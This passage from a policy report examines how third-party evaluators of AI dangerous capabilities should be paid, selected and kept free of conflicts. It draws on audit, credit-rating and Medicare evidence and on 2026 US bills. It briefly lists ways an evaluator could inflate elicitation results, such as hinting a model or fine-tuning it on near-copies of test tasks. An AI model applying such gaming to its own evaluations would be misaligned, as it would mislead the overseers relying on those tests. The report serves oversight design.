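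The bigger problem is that a bonus motivates evaluators only if they think they have a good enough chance of earning it. If the evaluator puts the chance of the capability at 10% instead of 30%, the same $200,000 buys 20 hours, and if they put it below about 7%, it buys none. The effort depends on the evaluator's opinion, which may be wrong. Buyers often want tests for capabilities that are unlikely but would be disastrous, and a finder's fee would have to be enormous to motivate a search for those. Requiring a minimum number of hours works much better in such cases.

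The formula leaves out the reasons people have for working well without extra pay. An evaluator who valued catching a dangerous capability as much as $200,000 would choose the same 75 hours with no bonus. Concern for reputation could have a similar effect if others are likely to discover what the evaluator missed. The smooth curve is also a simplification, because a new scaffold may produce nothing for 60 hours and then reveal a great deal.

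### What each kind of fee rewards

| Fee | What it rewards | How an evaluator can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Finishing cheaply | Stopping at the minimum, using junior staff and default tools, saving on computing |
| Hourly | Time on the timesheet | Padding hours, or spending them on work unlikely to find anything |
| Milestone | Completing agreed stages | Delivering documents with little work behind them |
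| Contingent on a find | Reported successes | Exaggerating, giving the AI model hints, ignoring capabilities that seem unlikely |

A flat fee is simple, and the buyer knows the price in advance. It works less well when evaluators compete on price, because the lowest bid is likely to come from whoever plans to do the least. Accountants have the same problem. *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), from IESBA, the international board that sets accountants' ethics standards, lists client pressure to reduce the audit fee as a factor in judging threats to independence. It suggests, as one safeguard, having a reviewer outside the audit team assess whether the fee is reasonable for the scope and complexity of the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes checking bids first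 for technical adequacy, security, expertise and staffing, then comparing prices only among those that pass.

Computing should be a separate item whatever the type of fee. If evaluators have to pay for tokens out of a flat fee, they save money each time they skip an attempt that would have failed. The buyer can remove that incentive fairly cheaply by reimbursing computing at cost, up to a high limit.

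Under hourly pay, an evaluator doesn't lose money by working longer, but isn't rewarded for working well. Suppose the buyer pays $250 an hour, which leaves the evaluator a profit of $50. The first hour of real searching still carries an expected loss of $300 in future business. An evaluator who thinks only about money would therefore bill for hours spent on work that doesn't risk that loss, such as repeating a set-up that has already failed. If poor methods cut the search speed from 0.02 to 0.005, a null result after 75 hours leaves a 23% chance that the capability exists, which is hardly better than a null result after 10 good hours.

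Hours are also a rough guide to skill. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a hacking contest for AI agents in which one participant spent 17 hours designing an agent and another team spent about 500. Both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so hourly contracts at the same rate would have paid the team nearly thirty times as much for the same result. However, the 17-hour participant had started from existing tools, and the longer effort may have produced a better agent, since the challenges were too easy to separate the best entries.

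Kalkar and colleagues recommend paying at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection, delivery of evidence that someone else can inspect, and submission of the final assessment. They would accept the work if competent evaluators did it and followed an approved plan, with any changes documented and justified. The paying body wouldn't need to see the findings, which Kalkar and colleagues think could threaten its impartiality. This amounts to a flat fee in instalments, except that the buyer can withhold money for missing work.

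The weakness of paying by stage is that an evaluator can follow a poor plan and still collect every payment. For elicitation, each stage should therefore require evidence of searching as well as a document. The buyer might release one payment when the evaluator has fixed the spurious failures, and another when they have met the rest of METR's stopping rule. Someone with technical knowledge would have to check a sample of the transcripts before each payment. The total fee should stay fixed, because paying for each failure fixed would give the evaluator a reason to look for trivial ones.

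Contingent pay can motivate effort that nobody observes because it rewards the outcome the buyer cares about, but it also rewards anything that looks like that outcome. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. An evaluator with a bonus at stake could similarly put hints in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on near-copies of the test tasks until it learns a skill it lacked. They could also count a run in which the model came across a solution file, or report one ability as several.

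### Whether to pay for finds

Nearly everyone agrees that evaluators shouldn't earn more for reporting that a model is safe, but people disagree about whether they should earn more for reporting that it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors either pay or credits to use its models, that some decline, and that no payment ever depends on the results. OpenAI gave a similar answer about private consultants in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks.

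More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on evaluators working inside AI developers to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. The letter also calls for funding arrangements that give these evaluators confidence they will stay funded after unflattering conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues rule out both pay that depends on a favourable result and extra pay for finding more failures.

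The signatories want *b* to be zero and *R* to be as close to zero as possible. OpenAI's policy covers only *b*. A developer can pay the same for good and bad news this year and still hire someone else next year, so *R* may remain large. One way to reduce *R* is a pooled fund that collects money from developers and chooses the evaluators itself. But even if *R* is zero, the evaluator has no financial reason to search beyond the minimum.

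Bounty advocates pay for exactly what Kalkar and colleagues want to prohibit. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for people who find safety problems, but warned that some properties are hard to discover even with bounties. Petrov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade Research, put up $7,500 in prizes for the teams whose AI agents did best in their contest. They argue that a single team can easily stop too early. On one hacking benchmark, the original testers reported success rates of up to 40% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and later work reached 92% with the same model after five weeks. That example shows how much testers can miss by stopping early, but it isn't evidence for prizes, because Petrov, Volkov and two colleagues did the later work as a research project, without a prize.

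#### Why accountants ban contingent fees

Opponents of contingent pay can point to accounting, which has a long tradition of restricting it. IESBA forbids contingent fees for audits, whether charged directly or through an intermediary. Under US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an accountant who takes a contingent fee from an audit client is not independent. South African rules for auditors, published with the *Auditing Profession Act, 2005 (Act No. 26 of 2005)*, extend the ban to all assurance work. The stated reason is that such fees create a self-interest threat so serious that no safeguard could make it acceptable.

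The SEC, the US securities regulator, explains its ban on contingent fees for auditors with the example of an auditor who charges $200,000, half of it payable only if the client sells shares to the public within a year. The auditor would then want the sale to succeed as much as the client does, and might overlook problems that could stop it. According to The Woman CPA (1990), the American accountants' professional institute (AICPA) reached a compromise with the Federal Trade Commission in 1988. It allowed contingent fees in general, but kept the ban on taking them from clients for whom the accountant did audits, reviews or similar work.

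The SEC's definition covers any fee that depends on a finding, so it would include a finder's fee for dangerous capabilities. The reason for the ban applies less clearly, because the SEC worried about auditors who share their clients' interests, whereas a bonus for finding a dangerous capability sets the evaluator's interests against the developer's. The bonus could even offset the risk of losing future business, which already discourages evaluators from finding such capabilities.

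Tax work offers a closer parallel. WICPA's *AICPA tells Congress to strike contingent fee provision in tax bill* (2025) reports that the AICPA objected to a provision in a US tax bill that would have prevented the Treasury from regulating contingent fees for tax returns. The AICPA was concerned that such fees could encourage preparers to file questionable returns. The preparer gains from a larger claim, and someone else has to discover that it is wrong. Paying evaluators for finds creates the same temptation to submit questionable ones.

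The accounting rules of both IESBA and the SEC make an exception for fees set by courts or other public authorities. The SEC reasons that a fee the parties didn't set is less likely to give them a shared interest. A finder's fee would therefore be easier to defend if a public body chose the amount and decided who had earned it. The SEC also lets a client add to the fee after the work is finished, as long as nobody agreed to it beforehand. Capability contracts should prohibit this, because if a developer paid evaluators extra after reassuring reports, they would soon expect it.

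#### Medicare's experience with paying for errors

Medicare has tried contingent pay on a large scale, and in one respect it has worked as intended. Medicare hires private firms, called recovery audit contractors, to look for payments it shouldn't have made. Shi (2022) notes that these firms earn a fee based on the payments they correct, so they go after the claims most likely to contain errors.

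*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023) estimates that the programme also saved the government $24 to $29 for each dollar Medicare spent on monitoring, with no evidence of harm to patients' health. Most of the saving came from hospitals ceasing to provide unnecessary care, rather than from money the auditors reclaimed. Capability tests have no direct equivalent to this deterrent effect, since being tested doesn't make an AI model less capable, although a developer might test more thoroughly if it expected paid searchers to follow.

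Appeals also overturned many of the auditors' denials. RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* reports official figures for 2019, when the contractors carried out 168,000 reviews and denied 35,000 payments. Providers appealed almost 20,000 of the denials, and 56% of those appeals, or about 11,000, succeeded at least in part. That is nearly a third of all the denials. Appeals overturned more than 91% of one contractor's denials of home health and hospice care.

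Defenders of the system cite a finding by independent reviewers hired by Medicare that the contractors were accurate 96% of the time on average, as reported in McKnight's, a trade publication. The two figures may be closer than they look. If accuracy counts every review, including those in which the auditor found nothing wrong, 11,000 mistakes in 168,000 reviews would be about 93% accuracy. But providers don't appeal every bad decision, and appeal bodies make mistakes too, so neither figure shows how often the auditors were right. The share of denials that fail is more relevant to judging exaggeration, because the auditors earn money only on denials.

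Medicare has responded by adding safeguards. According to Part B Insider's *Recovery Audit Contractorst*, a contractor now has to return its fee if it loses at any stage of appeal, whereas it used to keep the fee if it lost only at a later stage. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, also has to approve the topics that contractors review, and requires an outside accounting firm to audit each contractor every year. Medicare's advisory commission, MedPAC, voted to recommend linking the fee to how often appeals overturn a contractor's findings. The contractors are still at work in 2026, and MedPAC (2026) describes a new trial in which companies that review requests for treatment earn rewards for reducing unnecessary spending.

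This record suggests that contingent pay can get useful work done when the people accused of errors can appeal to a neutral party. It also suggests that exaggeration is common enough for a buyer to plan for it. Neither Shi's estimates nor the appeal figures include a comparison with auditors on fixed pay, so they don't show whether those auditors would have done better.

#### Comparing the two risks

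With the values used earlier, 26% of null results are wrong when the evaluator has no bonus and a 10-hour minimum. An evaluator who has the $200,000 bonus and works for 75 hours makes a genuine find in 23% of tests and finds nothing in the other 77%. Suppose they present one in ten of those unsuccessful searches as a find, undetected. Then about 8% of tests end in a false find, and a quarter of all reported finds are false. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but it shows that even infrequent exaggeration can make finds as unreliable as idleness makes null results.

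A false alarm is easier to correct than a missed capability. A reported find comes with prompts, tools and transcripts, so another team can rerun it and see whether it works again. To check a null result, someone has to repeat the search and do it better than the first time. A missed capability is also likely to do more harm than a false alarm, though after enough needless delays developers would become reluctant to let outsiders test their models.

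This advantage is greatest for hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't. It is much smaller for biology, where a claim that a model gave useful help with a dangerous protocol may depend on the opinion of an expert the evaluator chose. A finder's fee therefore makes sense for some hacking tests but would be a mistake for most biological ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on job design offers a way to resolve the dispute. They find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, with stronger incentives for the first. In a capability test, the evaluator who decides how far to search and writes the overall assessment would receive a fixed fee, paid in stages, with required minimums. Other people, who have no say in the assessment, could earn money for each find that someone else confirms. They might be competitors for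 a public prize or a second team under contract.

This arrangement meets the strongest objection to contingent pay, because nobody who gives an opinion on the model's safety gains from that opinion. A buyer who wants to follow the wording of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter should not also use the paid searchers as embedded evaluators. The arrangement also gives the main evaluator no financial reason to exceed the minimum, so the buyer has to set that minimum high enough. The buyer may also want to test the evaluator's thoroughness separately, for instance by paying it to find abilities the buyer has planted.

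A buyer who offers a finder's fee should define a find before the work begins, as a particular level of performance on tasks the searchers haven't seen. A single payment for reaching that level is safer than a payment per success, which would encourage searchers to split one ability into several. Before the buyer pays, a third party should reproduce the result from a fresh copy of the model, without the searchers' help, and check whether any fine-tuning taught the model the answers.

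Making searchers return the fee for a false find, as Medicare requires, isn't enough to discourage doubtful claims, because a searcher who returns the bonus is no worse off than one who never made the claim. The searcher has to lose something more. If a false find is worth $150,000 to the searcher and the checks catch 90% of false finds, an added penalty of about $17,000 for each one caught makes exaggeration unprofitable on average. If the checks catch only half, the penalty has to be $150,000, which few small teams could pay. The buyer could hold back part of the fixed fee until the checks are complete and take the penalty from that, but would usually do better to spend the money on stronger checks.

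## Choosing who selects and pays the evaluator

An evaluator on a fixed fee earns the same whatever it reports, but may still lose the next contract by reporting bad news. The size of that risk depends on who awards the contracts. In the bond market, a company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it, an arrangement called issuer-pays. AI testing works in much the same way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that organisations that assess AI are funded mostly by philanthropy and payments from developers, and that developers have a lot of control over the terms.

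Nobody has run an experiment that compares AI evaluators under different payers. The best evidence comes from auditors who measure factory pollution, and some also comes from credit ratings and company accounts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, which they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had needed a yearly audit, and many of them hired and paid a private firm to do it. The auditors visited a factory for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in its smoke and waste water.

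The rules already contained safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

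The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to remeasure 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
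- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

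Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of factories just inside the limit, at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, while the colleges placed only 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The reforms cut that figure by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5%.

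The reforms changed how individual firms reported and didn't just attract more honest firms. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked in both groups. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up their waste water. The estimate shrinks to about 0.11 when the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because honest reports gave factories little reason to fix small violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over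 ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a factory had only just exceeded it.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because all the reformed factories got the same package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they argue that some parts wouldn't work alone. If payment were central but assignment weren't random, factories could still look for a lenient auditor. Even a randomly assigned auditor could take a side payment, or keep the higher fee without doing more work, if no one repeated the measurements.

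Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But every reformed factory moved to the new pay scheme at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. Advocates of paying AI evaluators from a central fund can't cite the full 80% improvement unless their proposal also includes assignment and checks.

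The regulator kept much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the research, it approved random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but their measurements covered only two years. They warn that the effect could fade, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

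### Credit ratings

Bond ratings allow a comparison of the same service under two payers. In 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its ratings and began charging issuers. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

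While S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, namely those likely to bring in larger fees and those of lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain this pattern.

The comparison doesn't show that the lower ratings were the right ones. An agency with a contract may learn more from the issuer, including good news. After the agencies adopted issuer-pays, they predicted defaults more accurately and promptly relative to agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings also tended to precede higher issuer profits. A developer may similarly tell more to an evaluator it chose, so a buyer who takes away that choice needs another way to get that information.

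Competition between agencies may make issuer-pays worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that when Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings went up, matched the market's view of risk less closely, and became worse at predicting default. An issuer with three agencies to choose from can more easily find a generous one. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency would go to another.

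However, Fitch did not gain its business at random. It may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway, which could produce the same pattern even if competition had no effect. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) set out to correct for this problem. Becker and Milbourn's result is a reason to be careful about expanding the market for AI evaluators while developers choose them, but not a reason to keep the market small.

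Charging someone other than the rated company doesn't guarantee honest ratings either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which people acting as raters biased their ratings to suit the investments their clients held. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were better able to scrutinise the rating. Any payer who prefers a particular answer can influence the evaluator, so the best payer is one who gains from an accurate result.

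### Company auditors

Research on company audits is more favourable to issuer-pays. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and many used to buy consulting from the same firm. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested whether this extra income made American auditors less willing to warn that a struggling client might go out of business. They found no significant link between these warnings and either consulting fees or total fees. They attribute this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from losing one client.

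The study compared clients who paid more with clients who paid less. It did not compare auditors paid by their clients with auditors paid by someone else, so it could have missed a leniency common to the whole profession. But it suggests that dependence on a client is less harmful when mistakes are discovered and cost the auditor money. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

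Reputation will probably restrain AI evaluators less than it restrains accountants until someone routinely compares old null results with later discoveries. When a company fails, everyone can see that its auditor gave no warning. But a capability that an AI evaluator missed may go unnoticed for years, and if another team finds it later, the first evaluator can say that tools have improved since.

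### What carries over to AI

People who depend on a client tend to please the client, and this should be true of AI evaluators too. But their situation differs in three ways that affect what a buyer can do about it.

The first problem is the shortage of qualified people. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and more wanted to join than the researchers could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on third-party safety testing of the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If only two or three organisations can test a model for a given biological risk, assigning one at random changes little, and the developer will soon know them all.

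Developers also control access to their models. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may avoid unwelcome findings because they want access to the next model, and that worry would remain even if someone other than the developer paid them. Most AI developers take part in testing voluntarily, whereas in Gujarat a factory that submitted no audit risked closure, and in the year before the study the regulator had cut off power or water to about 10% of the factories.

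Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found a similar limit in 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. They recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing, funding and access to models. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never rated above partial independence on their scale. The sample is small, and the result partly reflects how they defined independence, but it supports the point that a buyer has to arrange both money and access.

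The third difference is that an AI evaluator has to search for a model's best performance as well as report it honestly. A pollution auditor follows a standard procedure, and a second visit can show that the first reading was false. The Gujarat reforms gave auditors a reason to report what they measured, but independence alone doesn't reward an AI evaluator for searching.

A developer can get a misleadingly low score from an honest evaluator by choosing one who is weak at elicitation. Suppose five evaluators would run the same hacking test on a model, and their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 6 points because some are better at elicitation than others. A developer who knows the evaluators well enough to pick the lowest scorer can expect a result of about 23%, while random assignment would give 30% on average. The highest scorer, at about 37%,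 would serve the buyer best, provided that its successes are genuine. Random assignment therefore stops the developer from choosing the weakest evaluator, but a body that knows which evaluators have done well before could improve on it by choosing a strong one.

One simulation deals directly with AI evaluators who depend on developers, but it is weak evidence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models six fictional developers who compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. In one version, the evaluator becomes a business that sells developers extra attempts at its tests, publishes their best results, and gives paying developers advance information about how it will score new tests.

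When language models made the developers' decisions, the gap between published scores and what customers got out of the products widened slightly, but Dave and colleagues ran this comparison only twice. The market became less concentrated in both runs, whereas it became more concentrated on average in 30 runs with fixed decision rules, though that increase could easily have been due to chance. Their settings also made any effect easier to see, because the advance information was valuable enough to have a noticeable effect and results appeared without the usual delay.

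Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction. The simulation also concerns leaderboards, where developers want high scores. Developers usually want low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, so a buyer can't assume the effect would even go in the same direction.

### Five ways to arrange it

| Arrangement | Who decides on the evaluator's next job | Main advantage | Main weakness |
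|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | The developer | Quick to set up, and the developer is likely to cooperate | Rewards lenient or less skilled evaluators |
| Regulator chooses, developer pays | The regulator | Works for a single case, without a permanent fund | Needs legal powers and a regulator who knows the field |
| Pooled fund assigns the evaluator | The fund's administrator | No developer controls an evaluator's income | Needs compulsory fees, and someone may capture the fund |
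| Philanthropy | The donor | Can start at once | Grants end, and the developer can refuse access |
| Public institute | The government | Its staff don't compete for contracts | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

If a buyer can change only one thing, it should take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A developer that chooses its evaluator can reward leniency even if the money passes through a fund, a problem Duflo and colleagues saw in central payment without random assignment. Without that choice, a developer has little to offer a lenient evaluator, even if it pays for the evaluation.

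Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a version of the second arrangement. It can require a financial firm to undergo and pay for a review by an outside expert. According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer, and only appointment by the regulator addresses the problem of firms choosing their own reviewers. A similar power over AI developers would suit investigations after an incident, when there is a clear reason to order a test and no time to set up a new institution.

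Grants from donors give evaluators more freedom than free credits for using a developer's models. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as money the evaluator controls until it runs out, whereas a provider can withdraw credits at its discretion. But philanthropy is unlikely to pay for every test a growing industry needs. Government institutes can be much larger. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, although its American counterpart had far less.

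Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. The idea is promising for risks that insurers cover. An insurer has much less reason to pay for a careful search for a capability if its policies exclude the worst effects of that capability, or if victims could never recover their losses from the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend more research on payment models and don't endorse any one.

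A developer that wants credible tests before any law requires them can copy parts of these arrangements. It could put several years' fees into a trust and let the trustees choose the evaluators. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta initially put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust, and that the trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends early. The board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, so the protection weakens as the money runs out. A developer could reduce this problem by committing to the next round of funding two years before the current round ends.

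A cheaper option is for the developer to commission several tests at once. An evaluator with contracts for the next four models has less to lose from an unfavorable report on the first. The developer should be able to cancel only for reasons set out in advance, such as a security breach, and a third party should decide whether those reasons apply.

### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. They designed it for independent verification organisations, a term that American lawmakers use for licensed third-party evaluators. One body would license the evaluators and review their work. An administrator under that body, but with separate governance, would collect the money and assign the jobs. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in running it. The process would go roughly like this:

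1. A law requires developers to pay fees in advance. The fees depend on the testing each developer is likely to need, including how many families of models it has, how much they change and how complex the tests are. A sliding scale keeps the cost proportionate for smaller companies. A public body approves the fees and the budget, and an independent auditor checks the accounts every year.
2. The administrator divides the money among five accounts. One pays for ordinary evaluations. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and responses to incidents. The others cover grants for shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and running costs.
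3. The administrator invites bids for a particular job. Each evaluator submits a plan that names the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence it needs. Developers may give technical advice on the invitation, but they can't vote on the winner.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms assigns the job. It rules out inadequate bids before comparing prices, and takes account of reviews of each evaluator's earlier work. If several are suitable, it can rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer may object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
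5. The administrator pays the evaluator as it completes agreed stages, whatever the findings. If later reviews find serious or repeated faults, the licensing body can stop giving the evaluator new work and reconsider its licence.

Kalkar and colleagues base the compulsory fees on two American examples. Public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies and taxpayers share the cost of the government's review of new medicines. These examples show that a law can make an industry pay for much of its own oversight. They are less useful as precedents for assigning evaluators to companies, because American companies still hire their own auditors and the officials who review medicines work for the government. Gujarat is a closer precedent for a central body that sends private evaluators to particular companies.

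For capability tests, the most valuable account is probably the protected reserve. The administrator releases this money when specified risks or evidence arise, and neither the developers nor the first evaluator can veto its use. The reserve could therefore pay for a second team to repeat the search after a suspicious null result. The plan would also need to require a minimum amount of elicitation in every bid.

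### Cost, matching and political capture

Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. At that pace, a hypothetical fund that tested every release from five developers for three kinds of danger would commission 90 tests a year, which would cost $27 million at an assumed $300,000 each. If the other four accounts took 30% of the budget, the total would be about $39 million, or just under $8 million per developer. The total is less than AISI's annual budget, and the fund could reduce it by giving minor updates a shorter test.

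Staff would be harder to find than money. At 480 hours per test, as in the earlier specimen contract, 90 tests would need about 23 people working full-time on elicitation, plus others to build the tasks, check the results and manage the computing. A field of a few hundred people could probably supply them, but not if each test needed a specialist in the same narrow subject. The fund should therefore begin with the few tests that matter most for release decisions, and use its grants to train evaluators where they are scarce.

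A central body may match a developer with the wrong evaluator, or keep sending new ones who spend half their time learning how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem in financial auditing and suggest that assignments of more than one year may be better where auditors need a long time to learn a client's books. An AI fund could keep a shortlist for each kind of test and assign an evaluator from it for, say, two years. The evaluator would then have time to build tools for that developer's models, and the fund would decide whether to renew the assignment. The evaluator and developer may become too friendly, which is a reason to have another evaluator repeat tests occasionally.

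Political capture is the most serious of the three objections. A government that controlled the fund could give work to its allies, order repeated tests of a company it disliked, or underfund the programme. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might be less exposed to political shifts, budget restrictions and salary limits. But the industry can gain influence over a private body, especially when most people with the right expertise have worked for or with developers.

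Published rules for assigning work would make favouritism easier to spot, and fixed terms would make it harder to remove committee members for displeasing someone. The fund could also publish how often it assigned each evaluator and how often it overrode the ranking of the bids. None of this would stop a determined government from changing the law, so it would be unwise to let the fund become the only source of independent testing. Philanthropic groups and foreign institutes could still test models that the fund neglected, if developers gave them access.

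### What the laws of 2026 require

American lawmakers passed or proposed several measures on independent testing in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues summarised the main ones as of October.

| Measure | Status | What it would do | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Requires large developers of the most advanced AI to have an independent audit on catastrophic risk every year from 2028 | Not specified |
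| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | Lets evaluators apply for official status, but doesn't require developers to use them | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five approved evaluators | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June | Provides for audits twice a year on catastrophic risk, and overrides some state laws | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
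| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July | Requires very large developers to have an assessment every six months | Department of Commerce |

Of the three state laws, only the one in Illinois requires developers to be audited. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the companies. If regulators and courts read that phrase as excluding only auditors who own shares in the developer, issuer-pays can continue. If they read it as also excluding auditors who rely on the developer for much of their income, few of today's private evaluators may qualify unless someone else starts paying them.

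California's law calls for evaluators to show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Official status should help buyers avoid unqualified evaluators, but a developer can still seek out a lenient one, with or without that status.

Connecticut lets a company whose system passes use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This may encourage more developers to have their systems tested, but it also makes a pass more valuable, and a company that can choose among up to five approved evaluators may look for the easiest one. The state could prevent this by assigning the evaluators itself, or by requiring companies to disclose every test they began.

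Both federal proposals would license evaluators, which addresses evaluators' competence more directly than it addresses the developer's power to choose among them. Kalkar and colleagues mention no pooled fund or compulsory assignment in their summary of the five measures. The six-monthly schedule is also slow, since a leading developer may release about three models between audits.

The Great American AI Act would also protect evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. Protection from suits over honest mistakes may attract more evaluators, and a small nonprofit could hardly survive a claim for a large disaster. However, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam thought fear of lawsuits was one of the two things that kept company auditors honest. If Congress removes that fear and leaves the choice of evaluator to developers, it should require another penalty for careless work,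 such as suspending the evaluator's licence.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. A capability test can rarely show that a disaster is imminent, because it measures what a model could do, not what someone is about to do with it. The factories in Gujarat cleaned up mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. If the government could rarely act, even a well-chosen, independent evaluator might have little effect on what developers do.

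## Writing conflict-of-interest rules

Even when a neutral fund chooses and pays an evaluator, the evaluator may still own shares in the developer, hope to work there or have close friends on its staff. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025), a conflict of interest exists whenever financial or personal considerations could compromise a researcher's judgement, so there can be a conflict even if nobody has behaved badly.

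In a capability evaluation, a conflict of interest can lead evaluators to put less effort into the search, or to write a gentler report than the results justify. Reduced effort is harder to spot, because a reader with the transcripts can see when a summary plays down a success, but the transcripts don't include methods the evaluators never tried, such as a scaffold they didn't build.

Buyers can ban a tie, require the evaluator to disclose it, keep the person who has it off the test (recusal), or impose a waiting period between jobs. A ban suits ties that evaluators can easily do without, such as shares. Rules about jobs need to be milder because qualified people are scarce and some of the best have worked for a developer.

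### What the AI Evaluator Forum requires

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models and builds tools for overseeing them, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

AEF-1 has three main requirements on conflicts of interest. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, the evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and it must disclose potential conflicts with each evaluation. The checklist has questions about shareholdings and about staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

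The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026 is stricter, though it covers only embedded evaluators. Its signatories want developers to use organisations that AI companies don't own or govern, and that do no other significant business with those companies. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control. They also want each developer to use several organisations with different outlooks, let them publish their disagreements, and give them reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

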